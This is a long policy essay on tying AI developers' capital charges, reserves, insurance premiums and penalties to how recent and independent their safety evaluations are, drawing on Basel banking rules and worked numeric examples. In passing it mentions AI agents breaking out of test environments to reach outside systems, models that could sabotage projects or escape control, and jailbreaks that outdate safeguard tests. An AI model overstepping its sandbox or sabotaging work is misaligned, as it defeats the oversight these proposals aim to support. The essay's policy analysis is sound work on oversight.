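The Basel Committee gives banks two ways to pass. A bank can show at least 24 real prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or 100 in the past 12 months. In both cases, only one price a day counts. A bank with two prices every month would pass, but one whose 24 prices all came from January would fail. The 100-price option does less to ensure that prices are recent, because a bank that collected them all between January and May could still pass in December.

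If a risk factor fails, the bank must hold capital against a stress scenario for that factor that is at least as cautious as the model's calculation. If the bank can't offer a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss, according to the Basel Committee. A pessimistic assumption replaces the bank's old prices, which no longer count even partially.

The same approach would work well for Larkfield's sabotage test, which was already out of date when the company released its model. Until Larkfield reported a new test, a regulator would assume that the released model was willing and able to sabotage projects, and would require safeguards strong enough for such a model. This requirement is strict, but Larkfield could end it by rerunning one test.

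An AI rule shouldn't copy the Basel numbers. Trading produces prices as a by-product, but somebody has to carry out each evaluation, and the few qualified evaluators couldn't keep up with 24 outside evaluations a year for every hazard. The rule would also need to consider the model version, because the model may have changed since last month's test, whereas a bond is still the same bond a month after it was priced.

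Banks may buy price data from an outside supplier only if someone audits the supplier's data. If the audit is unsatisfactory, the supervisor can stop the bank from using the data. A regulator could treat testing contractors the same way and deny a developer credit for every test that used a contractor's faulty grader.

In a crisis, trading can dry up and leave many banks without recent prices at the same time. Supervisors may then relax the test, but the Basel Committee says this should not lower capital requirements. AI developers could face a similar problem if a new jailbreak made all their safeguard tests out of date at once. A regulator might reasonably give them extra time to retest, as long as none of them loosened their safeguards in the meantime.

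### Choosing among credit ratings

When a bank lends money, some countries let it use outside credit ratings to decide how much of the loan counts towards its capital requirement. This share is the loan's risk weight. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* explains what happens if the bank's chosen agencies disagree:

- With one rating, the bank uses that rating's risk weight.
- With two, it uses the higher risk weight.
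- With three or more, it takes the two lowest risk weights and uses the higher of them.

Suppose a bank lends $100 million, and three agencies' ratings correspond to risk weights of 20%, 50% and 100%. If the bank uses only the most generous agency, $20 million of the loan counts toward its risk-weighted assets. If it adds the middle one, $50 million counts. If it also adds the harshest, the figure stays at $50 million, because that agency's risk weight isn't among the two lowest.

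A bank's capital requirement is no higher when a loan has only one credit rating, and getting a second rating can only leave the requirement unchanged or raise it. The Basel Committee forbids banks to "cherry-pick" ratings or change agencies arbitrarily, which makes it harder to use the most generous agency for each loan. But a safety rule would also have to set a higher capital requirement for any hazard with only one evaluation, or developers would have a reason not to ask for another.

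The rule for three ratings would also be wrong for dangerous abilities. A credit rating is an opinion about the future, so ignoring the harshest of three may be reasonable, but one verified success at a dangerous task outweighs any number of failures. The Basel rule also counts ratings regardless of whether the agencies share a method. It would count Larkfield's biology tests as three ratings, even though their errors are probably correlated.

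The conditions for recognising a rating agency are more useful. An agency should disclose when a single client provides 10% or more of its annual revenue, and how much it earns from a client for other services. Under the same conditions, an AI evaluator with five equal clients would have to disclose all of them, and Accenture would have to disclose its other income from Anthropic.

Supervisors also want an agency's method to have at least one year of rigorous back-testing, and preferably three. That would be hard to require of AI evaluators, because models may already score near the maximum on a test with a three-year record. Evaluators could more easily show a record for their general method, such as how often they had found deliberately hidden abilities.

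### Mehta's three measures

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts bank capital rules to the models that developers use inside their own companies. The paper focuses on these models because they are often the most capable and least regulated. A government coordinator would collect three measures for each model, and worse figures would automatically lead to tighter controls.

The first measure, compute at risk, estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

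compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A measures its autonomy from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R uses a similar scale to measure its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A model in a sealed environment would have an R close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum R for the most capable models. The Hugging Face break-in shows why the minimum is needed, since OpenAI's agents reached systems that their test environment should have blocked.

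A and R are measured relative to the rest of the industry, so an old model's score can fall when competitors release more autonomous models. This is odd for a measure of potential damage, because the old model hasn't become any safer. Mehta argues that a relative scale suits a system meant to monitor the whole industry.

Red-team hours measure how thoroughly people have attacked the model. Each evaluator's hours, h, are multiplied by a weight for independence, i, and another for access, a:

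weighted hours = the sum of h × i × a over all evaluators

Evaluation hours are weighted by the evaluator's access to the model: 1.0 for full access to its internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, 0.4 for the ordinary developer interface with higher usage limits, and 0.2 for ordinary queries only. Fewer weighted hours mean more uncertainty about the model, and therefore tighter controls.

The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. A low score suggests that the model's good behaviour is fragile.

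Mehta would also tighten the controls on every leading developer when capabilities were rising unusually fast, and relax them when progress slowed. The coordinator would look for weaknesses that several companies share, such as reliance on the same evaluation suite or a jailbreak that works on two companies' models. Individual audits could easily miss these, because each auditor sees one company.

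### How 1,680 hours become 588

In Mehta's example, a leading developer uses "Model X" as a research agent. About 400 researchers use the model, and it can write to a system that builds the company's software. It took 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying these three figures gives the compute at risk, 3.15 × 10^25.

Mehta sets the controls using the upper ends of the uncertainty ranges rather than this central estimate. Those values, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, give about 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty.

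Mehta blames the developer's incomplete disclosure of the model's tools, which widened the range for autonomy. But even if full disclosure had settled autonomy at 0.70, the result would have been 5.25 × 10^25, still in the strictest tier. To qualify for a lower tier, the developer would also have had to reduce the uncertainty about reach.

Three red teams have tested the model:

| Red team and access | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
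|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outsiders, can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute, developer interface | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for this tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75. Mehta lists four consequences:

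- The model may write only to an approved list of destinations on the network.
- It loses its connection to the software-building system until an independent audit is complete.
- The developer may not give it more users or tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it before the developer can ask for a lighter tier.

These limits are all operational and don't require the developer to set aside money. They are still capital-like consequences, meaning costs or restrictions that rise automatically as a developer's testing becomes weaker or less certain. Losing a useful research agent for a few weeks could easily cost a developer more than a $1 million fine.

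The weights also give the developer a reason to provide better access. The government institute is fully independent, but each of its hours counts as only 0.4 because its access is limited. With full access, its 80 hours would count in full. If the hired outsiders had full access too, the total would rise to 720 without anyone working more hours.

But the developer could reach 1,000 using only its own staff, who would need about 3,300 hours, or two people's work for a year. The formula also doesn't distinguish between hazards, so a developer could spend every hour on biology and get the same total. Mehta wants a pilot to discount hours that repeat other evaluators' work, which would help. A regulator should also set a minimum for each severe hazard and require outsiders to work some of the hours.

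### Adding an age term

Mehta intends the controls to depend on recent figures, over a period of weeks to a few quarters, but his formula adds up testing hours regardless of when the testing took place. As written, an hour of red-teaming from two years ago counts as much as one from last week.

Giving evaluation hours a half-life would fix this. One illustrative formula, which isn't part of Mehta's proposal, multiplies each evaluator's weighted hours by 0.5^(t/6), where t is the age of those hours in months, so that they lose half their value every six months.

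Suppose the hired outsiders tested Model X a year ago and the other two teams have only just finished. Two half-lives have passed since the outsiders' tests, so their 196 weighted hours now count as 49, and the total falls from 588 to 441. If all three teams had finished a year ago, the total would be 147.

The six-month half-life is a guess. With a half-life of three months, the total would be about 404, and with a year it would be 490. Model X fails in every case, but the choice of half-life would matter a lot to a developer close to the minimum. With a six-month half-life, a developer would need to add roughly 115 weighted hours a month to stay at 1,000, so it couldn't do all its testing before launch and then stop.

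Age is still a crude measure, so it would be better to set the hours to zero after a listed event, such as major new training, and use the half-life for gradual changes that nobody has noticed. Larkfield's hours on its sabotage test would then have fallen to zero when the company trained the model again in July.

### Chatwell's reserve

Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI, wants developers to hold actual money. Each would keep a reserve equal to a percentage of its token revenue, the income from customers who pay for the text a model processes. (A token is a short piece of text.) The percentage would depend on what the model can do and how well anyone can verify its behaviour. He offers these figures as an illustration:

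| Type of model | Evidence about it | Reserve | On revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Formal proof covers more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% | $0.1–0.3 billion |
| General, audited | It passed standard evaluations and thorough outside red-teaming | 5–10% | $0.5–1 billion |
| Highly capable, unverifiable | Nobody can verify its reasoning, and it can act autonomously | 20–35% or more | $2–3.5 billion or more |

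Unlike a fine, the reserve still belongs to the developer, but the developer can't use the money for something more profitable. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the reserve for an unverifiable model is $1 billion to $3 billion larger than for an audited model. If tying up money costs the developer 10% a year, after any interest the reserve earns, the extra reserve costs $100 million to $300 million a year. That is at least 100 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

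Not all of this would reward better testing, because the tiers also differ in capability. A developer with a highly capable autonomous model might commission every available test and still not reach the audited tier. It might get there sooner by selling a weaker model. Chatwell would probably welcome that, since he wants developers to reduce risk before they expand. But because the reserve also depends on capability, it is a poor measure of how up to date a developer's tests are.

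To reward testing alone, a regulator could compare models of the same capability. For example, developers of highly capable models might have to reserve 35% of revenue with old or single evaluations, but 20% with recent, independent ones. A developer with $10 billion of revenue would then free $1.5 billion by testing well, saving $150 million a year. That would pay for up to 150 AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' minimum price of $1 million each.

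Revenue is also an awkward basis for the charge. Models that a developer uses only internally and open models that people download for free earn no token revenue, so they would need no reserve, however dangerous they were. Mehta's restrictions would work better for internal models, because those restrictions depend on what the model can reach.

Chatwell prefers a reserve to insurance because the money is available before anything goes wrong. He also expects a reserve requirement to affect share prices, since investors would value a company less if they expected its future models to need large reserves. He suggests that the companies that use AI could bear the charge instead, and would then look for safer models. That might work for a bank choosing a customer-service system, but a customer usually knows much less about a model's tests than the developer does.

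### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet by comparing its stated loans with its contracts and payments, and by confirming that both sides of the accounts match. Mehta concedes that no similar check exists for an AI model's autonomy or reach. Lenders and investors also don't continuously price a particular model's risk, so a regulator can't compare its own estimate with a market price.

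Mehta replies that he is borrowing what the bank rules do, not claiming that the quantities are alike. He argues that banks' risk-weighted assets are also estimates, and supervisors have still found them useful. This is a fair defence of using estimates, but banks' estimates are checked against 250 days of results a year. Mehta's measures would have no such regular test unless someone added one, such as the checks with hidden abilities.

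The weights are also invented. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and gives no evidence for the independence weights in his example. Model X would meet the minimum number of hours if he had given the developer's own team an independence weight of about 0.65, more than double the 0.3 he chose. The example's result is therefore fairly robust, but small changes to the weights could decide closer cases. Mehta wants a pilot to adjust the numbers, so 588 is an illustrative figure until then, not a measurement.

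He also warns that ratios and tiers could look rigorous and give false assurance. A minister might hear that a model had met its capital requirement and assume it was safe. Publishing the uncertainty ranges and every assumption would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Developers could also manipulate the figures, as banks have done by choosing assumptions that made their assets look less risky. The Basel Committee responded by limiting how far a bank's own model could reduce its requirement. If the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of $100 million and the bank's model gives $50 million, the bank must use at least $72.5 million. Mehta proposes scoring autonomy and reach with standard tables and having developers publish both their own figure and the standard one. Auditors could inspect the scoring, and developers would face penalties for serious misreporting.

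These protections would help more with compute at risk than with red-team hours. An hour counts the same whether the tester finds a serious flaw or repeats last month's prompts. A developer could meet the minimum by hiring slow or unimaginative testers, and would get less credit for hiring efficient ones. The hours should probably count only if an outside reviewer has checked a sample of the work. Even that wouldn't stop a developer from hiding a capability to avoid stricter controls, a danger Mehta acknowledges.

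The most serious objection is that money can't compensate for some of the harms. Capital works for banks because their losses are financial. A reserve of $3.5 billion could compensate the victims of a hacking attack, but it couldn't bring back people killed by an engineered virus. Mehta points out that a central bank can lend to a failing bank in an emergency, but nothing similar exists for a model that has escaped control. Catastrophe bonds and insurance have the same limit, since they also pay out after the harm.

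When a reader raised this point, Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but argued that policymakers can control the financial side, and called it "probably the only stick they have to hand". That is an overstatement, because the European Commission can already order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. But he is right that a reserve can influence a developer before any harm occurs, by making weak testing expensive.

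So the consequence should depend on the hazard. A reserve makes sense for harms that money can repair, and it may leave funds to compensate victims. For hazards that could kill many people, Mehta's restrictions are better, because cutting a poorly tested model off from the network makes the harm less likely. The restrictions would also constrain a wealthy developer that could pay a $300 million charge and carry on, since it could not pay to keep network access.

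### Has any regulator adopted such a rule?

Apparently no one had tied AI developers' capital requirements to safety testing by July 2026, when Mehta published his proposal. He found no full equivalent of his safety measures in existing AI governance, and no equivalent of controls that tighten when capabilities surge. He would also put the most important developers in a stricter tier, as the Basel rules do with the world's most important banks. The closest precedent in AI governance was the European Union's category of models with systemic risk. Government bodies with their own AI experts, another part of his plan, already existed, including the AI Security Institute, CAISI and the EU's AI Office.

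Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that legislators could later turn into law. For the United States, he suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive reports and that CAISI do the technical work. Neither could require developers to report incidents, and he describes CAISI as focused on innovation, so developers would have to cooperate voluntarily.

He would test the system through exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider or an attack on the software used in training. Organisers would measure how quickly people responded and whether they fixed the problem. The exercises could show that the reporting system worked, but not that 1,000 weighted hours make a model safer than 588. That would require tracking many models after testing, as part of the pilot, to see whether outsiders later found fewer serious flaws in those with more weighted hours.

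## What insurers can check and charge for

An insurer can charge a developer more if its safety testing is weak, without waiting for a new law, and can set conditions that apply for the length of the policy.

### From application to claim

A business that wants insurance usually starts by filling in a questionnaire. The insurer's underwriters use the answers to judge the risk and decide whether to insure the business and on what terms. Underwriters at Beazley already ask applicants structured questions about how they govern their AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. They could also ask for the facts in an evaluation record, such as the date of each test, the version tested and who supplied the grader.

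An applicant's answers about itself are weak evidence. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how cyber insurers relied on long annual questionnaires before they began scanning customers' systems continuously. An AI insurer can commission its own test from the start. The reinsurer Munich Re, for example, insures an AI mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, underwriters often base AI policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit of the technology. The insurer has a reason to make these tests strict because it will pay for the failures they miss.

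The results can then affect the premium. Suppose an invented travel agency, Hollins, uses an AI agent to change customers' bookings. A serious claim would cost the insurer $1 million on average, and the insurer adds 50% to its expected claims to cover costs and profit. All the figures are made up:

| Evidence about the agent | Assumed chance of a claim each year | Expected claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
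| Old tests only | 5% | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| One recent independent test | 3% | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Two recent independent tests | 2% | $20,000 | $30,000 |

If a test costs $20,000, the first one saves Hollins $30,000 and pays for itself. The second saves only $15,000, so Hollins wouldn't buy it. An insurer that wanted two tests would have to require the second or pay for it. If the insurer covered 50 businesses that used the same agent, it could commission one test for all of them at $400 per business.

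The insurer can also raise the deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. With old tests and a $100,000 deductible, Hollins' premium would fall from $75,000 to $67,500, but the agency would pay $100,000 itself whenever the agent failed badly.

A test can go out of date before the policy ends. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If the agent's supplier switched to a new model in March, Hollins could lose its cover without knowing about the change. A fairer policy would require Hollins to retest within, say, 30 days of learning about a change, and end the cover only if it didn't.

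Under Munich Re's aiSure policy, the insurer and the customer agree on a target for the system's accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system misses it. This gives Munich Re a reason to ask for new tests, because it bears the cost when an old test no longer predicts how the system performs.

If Hollins ignored its duty to retest and the agent then cancelled hundreds of holidays, the insurer might refuse the claim. Insurers can already do this when a policyholder breaks the terms of the contract, for instance through gross negligence. The threat would encourage retesting, but a refusal could leave Hollins' customers without compensation. It would be better for the insurer to pay the customers and then recover the money from Hollins.

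### Exclusions and specialist cover

So far, most insurers have responded to AI by preparing to exclude it from coverage. CSIS cites a report from April 2026 that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited by Bloomberg Law. An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, secured the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

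The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An exclusion that broad removes the same cover however thoroughly a business has tested its agent, so it gives the business no insurance reason to test.

Older policies don't reward testing either. A report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers AI insurance, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent". PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) explains that this exposure falls under conventional policies whose prices mostly ignore it. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the AIUC report. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

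A few specialists offer explicit AI cover. Munich Re and AIUC cover up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla AI covers up to $25 million. These limits would be ample for Hollins. But specialists find it easier to insure a company that controls its own model, because they can inspect how the company trained and checked it. AXA XL's generative AI cover, for example, excludes businesses that only use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT.

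### The AIUC-1 standard

The closest link between testing and insurance so far is probably AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs. AIUC itself tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts and decides whether to issue a certificate.

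A company that already governs its AI well may be able to get certified in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Schellman (2026), a compliance firm that became the first authorised auditor in February, describes quarterly tests of each agent after certification.

There are still few auditors. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, gained full accreditation in November after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service platform. BSI, the British standards body, also audits companies' operational controls for the certificate. Certified companies include Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. ElevenLabs was the first to take out a policy backed by AIUC-1. The insurers judged its risk from more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026).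 Most of these details come from companies that sell or hold the certificate, and the details don't include how many agents failed.

Quarterly testing guards against outdated results much better than an annual questionnaire does. But if a supplier replaces the model the day after a test, the certificate could rest on a test of the old model for nearly three months. AIUC should also retest after major changes. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself recommended that assurance conclusions be "subject to appropriate refresh".

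Lack of independence is a bigger weakness. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and offers the insurance. Under the counting rule for evaluations, its 5,000 simulations count as one evaluation, even if several firms audit the paperwork. If several insurers base their prices on the same simulations, a single risk that the simulations miss could lead all of them to charge too little.

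AIUC would have a strong reason to be strict if it paid when certified agents failed, but it is unclear how much it would pay. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by the AI security company Mindgard, mentions media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. If so, its partners presumably bear most of the losses. They could protect themselves by paying another tester to attack a sample of certified agents.

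### Cover for frontier developers

A certificate for an AI booking agent gives little information about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. A frontier developer also needs far more cover than a travel agency. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. AIUC's report estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, more than 300 times OpenAI's reported cover.

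Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo told the Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

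Developers limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. If Hollins had paid OpenAI $60,000 in that time, it could usually recover no more than that, even if a fault in the model cost it $1 million. Hollins' insurer would bear much of the rest, so it has a strong interest in the developer's tests, but no contract lets it see them.

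### Bonds that cost more when testing is weak

Investors might be able to supply some of the missing cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which reinsurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes.

Investors in a catastrophe bond would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly coupon, similar to an insurance premium. The investors would get their money back when the bond ended unless a catastrophe occurred first, in which case some or all of it would pay for the damage.

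The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the money invested each year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want an additional four to six times that amount, making the coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million.

Each developer's coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent rating of the developer's safety practices. Nobody has built this index yet, but under the proposal, an industry consortium or standards authority could combine the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

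The index could account for old and overlapping tests. For example, a developer might pay one extra percentage point for each severe hazard with fewer than two up-to-date, independent evaluations. On a $100 million bond, each point would cost $1 million a year. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, fell short on biology, cyber and loss of control, so it would pay an extra $3 million a year. That might persuade it to commission better tests. But anyone who stood to gain from a better or worse rating would put pressure on the evaluators behind the index.

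The bond also needs a trigger, the event that makes investors lose their money. A court award would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but harder to define well. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might have set off such a trigger, although CSIS says none of the summer's breakouts caused substantial real-world harm. The trigger could also be total losses across the industry, which would avoid disputes about which company was to blame but make careful developers share the cost of a careless one's failures. The proposal suggests a compromise in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

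Even $500 million is only 0.5% of AIUC's estimate for a catastrophe, though the proposal's forecast is that the market will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Investors may also dislike a bond that loses money when their technology shares are falling. According to the proposal, if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers assume. But investors might also stay away because they did not know how to judge the risk.

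### Have insurers made other industries safer?

Many advocates of AI insurance point to the history of other kinds of insurance. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer, owned by its policyholders, in Philadelphia. It improved firefighting equipment and encouraged people to build in brick, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Property insurers later paid for the development of standards and certificates for electrical equipment. Since 1959, American car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

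These insurers seem to have worked mainly through research, inspections and standards, and the accounts don't isolate the effect of premiums. Trout credits insurers with contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the 20th century, but roads, medical care and traffic laws also improved. He also notes that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after American laws had made employers clearly liable for injuries. Both the laws and insurers' inspectors may have contributed to that fall.

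Nuclear power gives better evidence that insurers can judge a rare danger. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Trout says this was roughly right, while the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. American operators also had to share the cost of a major accident at any of their plants. Reddy writes in a newsletter that this was partly why they set up an industry body to monitor each other's safety.

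Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that it had largely failed to make customers more secure, according to CSIS. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, kept their security requirements shallow and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped to finance attacks by reimbursing ransoms. Trout replies that cyber insurers now agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second login step. Their requirements have improved, but that doesn't show that their customers have suffered fewer attacks.

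Trout has a professional interest in the answer because he is a research fellow at AIUC, though he finished the research before joining and AIUC didn't fund it. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who founded AIUC, wrote about fire insurance with him.

Insurance for businesses that use AI looks more like cyber insurance, because there are many customers and insurers can't easily see what they are insuring. Insurance for frontier developers could look more like nuclear insurance, because there are few developers and each could suffer badly from another's accident. But it took laws to make nuclear operators buy insurance and share the cost of accidents.

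### Little data and losses that arrive together

Insurers usually set prices using past claims, but AI has produced few, and they vary widely in size. A chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a claim of at least $110 million over a false AI summary. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation. Another essay on AI Frontiers proposes that the US government write catastrophe scenarios and ask insurers to estimate the losses, as it already does for terrorism. This would give estimates of the damage but not of its likelihood. Safety evaluations could help insurers judge the likelihood by showing whether current models can do what a scenario assumes.

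More data won't stop losses from happening at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in far fewer than one year in 100. But if all the businesses use the same model and a single fault affects them all, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

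Under most proposals, the government would cover the largest losses. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes making developers buy private cover, creating an industry pool for smaller recurring losses, and leaving extreme losses to federal reinsurance. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government protect developers against catastrophic liability in return for compulsory, risk-based fees. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and scoring their answers with a method meant to reward honesty. Without fees, a government guarantee would remove much of a developer's financial reason to test. The fees could rise when a developer's tests were old or not independent.

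### Insurers that cannot see the model

Few insurers have the staff to examine a frontier model, and even skilled staff need access to it. The insurance broker Gallagher warns that restricted releases, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos, keep the most capable models away from the people insurers rely on to evaluate them. CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organizations, whose reports insurers could use.

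Compulsory insurance could also help evaluators get access. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would demand accurate assessments because they would pay for mistakes. If a developer couldn't operate without cover, and insurers wouldn't sell it without an outside test, the developer would have to let an evaluator in even if it expected a bad result.

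### When cover weakens care

Insurance can make policyholders careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Deductibles and requirements to retest reduce it. Trout argues that insurance can still make an industry safer if its companies already take too little care, as he thinks AI developers do because of competition.

An insurer may also find it cheaper to prevent lawsuits than accidents. After some cyberattacks, Trout writes, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer with the same motive might prefer that a developer skip tests that could reveal a danger. Trout proposes disclosure laws and no-fault liability for catastrophes. Under no-fault liability, the developer would owe damages even if no one could prove negligence,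 so avoiding the test would save the insurer nothing.

### Damage beyond what a developer could pay

If a developer worth $200 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money, but only as much as insurers were willing to risk. If they refused to sell enough cover, Trout suggests that governments could more or less force them to offer it through a shared pool.

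Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a regime in which developers would share any damages that one of them couldn't pay. Victims would receive more, and each developer would have a reason to watch its rivals' safety. But a careful developer might have to pay for harm caused by a careless one, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt them all.

Developers could also form a mutual insurer. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that it would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research because its members' money would be at stake. Members would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to want strict tests, whereas developers that only funded auditors jointly might all prefer lenient ones. The mutual would need its own staff to handle test results, since members would be reluctant to show them to competitors.

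A developer could avoid this scrutiny by using a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered one. A captive can set money aside, as the developer could itself, but it is unlikely to challenge its owner's tests. A law requiring developers to have insurance should therefore not let them rely on a captive alone.

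## How developers respond to checks and penalties

Fines, capital charges and insurance premiums make it more expensive to release a model based on old tests. But a developer that cares only about money will run new tests only if skipping them would cost more than running them.

### When retesting pays

Larkfield, the invented developer, has trained its model further and must decide whether to test it again before release. New tests would cost $5 million and delay the release by two weeks, and each week of delay would cost $20 million. Retesting would therefore cost $45 million in total. It saves Larkfield money if:

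chance of detection × penalty > cost of tests + cost of delay

If Larkfield thinks it has a 30% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $150 million. At 5%, it must exceed $900 million.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed with a two-week delay | Penalty needed with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $900 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $450 million | $50 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $17 million |
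| 60% | $75 million | $8 million |

A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation of SB 53, wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain, unless a court found more than 45 violations. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which is enough if the chance of detection is above 7.5%.

Most of Larkfield's cost comes from the delay. If it booked evaluators early and they worked while its engineers prepared the launch, it might lose no time, and a much smaller penalty would be enough to make it retest. Regulators could get more retesting by helping developers test quickly, without raising fines.

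The new tests might also reveal a problem. A 10% chance of finding one that takes another ten weeks to fix raises the expected cost of retesting by $20 million, to $65 million. If a developer that skips retesting has a 30% chance of being caught, the penalty would then have to exceed $217 million to deter it. So it takes a larger penalty to make a developer test a model it suspects is dangerous, even though those tests matter most.

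### Reputation, liability and customers

Larkfield also has reasons to retest that don't depend on a regulator. If skipping the tests raised the risk of a serious incident by one percentage point, and the incident would cost $2 billion in damages and lost customers, retesting would save $20 million on average. The penalty needed at a 30% chance of detection would then fall from $150 million to $83 million. If skipping the tests raised the risk by more than 2.25 percentage points, retesting would be worth its cost even without a penalty.

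Delaney, Guest and Williams considered three commercial reasons for safety research in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024): reputation, regulation and making products more useful. They expected a good reputation for safety to attract customers and skilled staff, but didn't measure the effect. Of the 80 relevant papers they found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 were about improving human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, and only nine were about safety evaluations. This is consistent with companies preferring safety work that improves their products, although they may have done other work without publishing it.

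Customers may pay more for a safer model, but the developer won't necessarily receive enough of that money to justify making the model safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The businesses bear the cost of accidents and bargain with the provider over its fees. Both sides can pay for additional safety training.

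In this model, competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a business with fewer costly accidents can take sales from its rivals. The provider may spend too little. For example, if extra safety work costs the provider $15 million and saves five businesses $5 million each, the $25 million total saving exceeds the cost. But if the provider can recover only half the saving through higher fees, it gets $12.5 million and loses $2.5 million.

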